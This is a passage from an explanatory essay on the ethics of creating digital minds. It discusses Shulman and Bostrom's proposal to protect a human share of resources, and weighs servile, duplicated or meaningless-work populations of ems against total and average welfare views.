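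The bargain also has to last after humans are hugely outnumbered and no longer needed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to keep the arrangement. They compare protecting the human share to how we already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British royal family. But they recognise that engineering minds to consent to human privileges might be objectionable even if the result was fair. They also think governments would have to regulate AI reproduction, because firms and states may lack the sympathy that parents usually have for their children and could create minds whose lives aren't good enough.

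### What the sums leave out

World C ranks first or second on the total, average and critical-level views, so a cautious founder might decide to create it. But we can't tell from a score of 40 what kind of minds the 100 billion ems are, or what they do all day.

Such a population might be entirely servile. A hundred billion minds like Klara could be very happy while believing that they mattered less than the people they served. If self-respect is part of well-being, they should score less than 40. But Schwitzgebel thinks self-respect is valuable for its own sake. If he is right, giving these minds self-respect could improve the world even if nobody's score changed.

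The 100 billion minds might also be copies of a single contented accountant. If duplicates count separately, their total well-being is the same as that of 100 billion different people who are equally contented. Many of us would still prefer the different people, just as we might regret the loss of a language even if its last speakers were happy to switch to English. That preference is about which population to create, and it doesn't make an existing copy worth less. If her computer caught fire, saving her would be just as important as saving someone with no duplicates.

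The ems in C might also live like Otto and sort random numbers with great enjoyment. If a lack of meaning makes their lives worse for them, we should lower their scores, but the total view has no rule for how much. If it makes the world worse in some other way, we need to include something besides welfare in the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that count several kinds of value can give plausible verdicts on many of these cases, but it is hard to stop them from giving implausible ones too, because there is no clear way to weigh the values against one another.

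We don't need such a rule when other things are equal. If a founder could make either 100 billion minds like Otto or 100 billion who were just as happy and had work worth loving, she should make the second population. But suppose the better work cost more, and she could afford only 90 billion minds who had it. At 40 each, their total happiness would be 3.6 trillion instead of 4 trillion. Most of us would probably still choose the 90 billion, and we might even choose 50 billion. Whether we should choose one billion is much harder to say.
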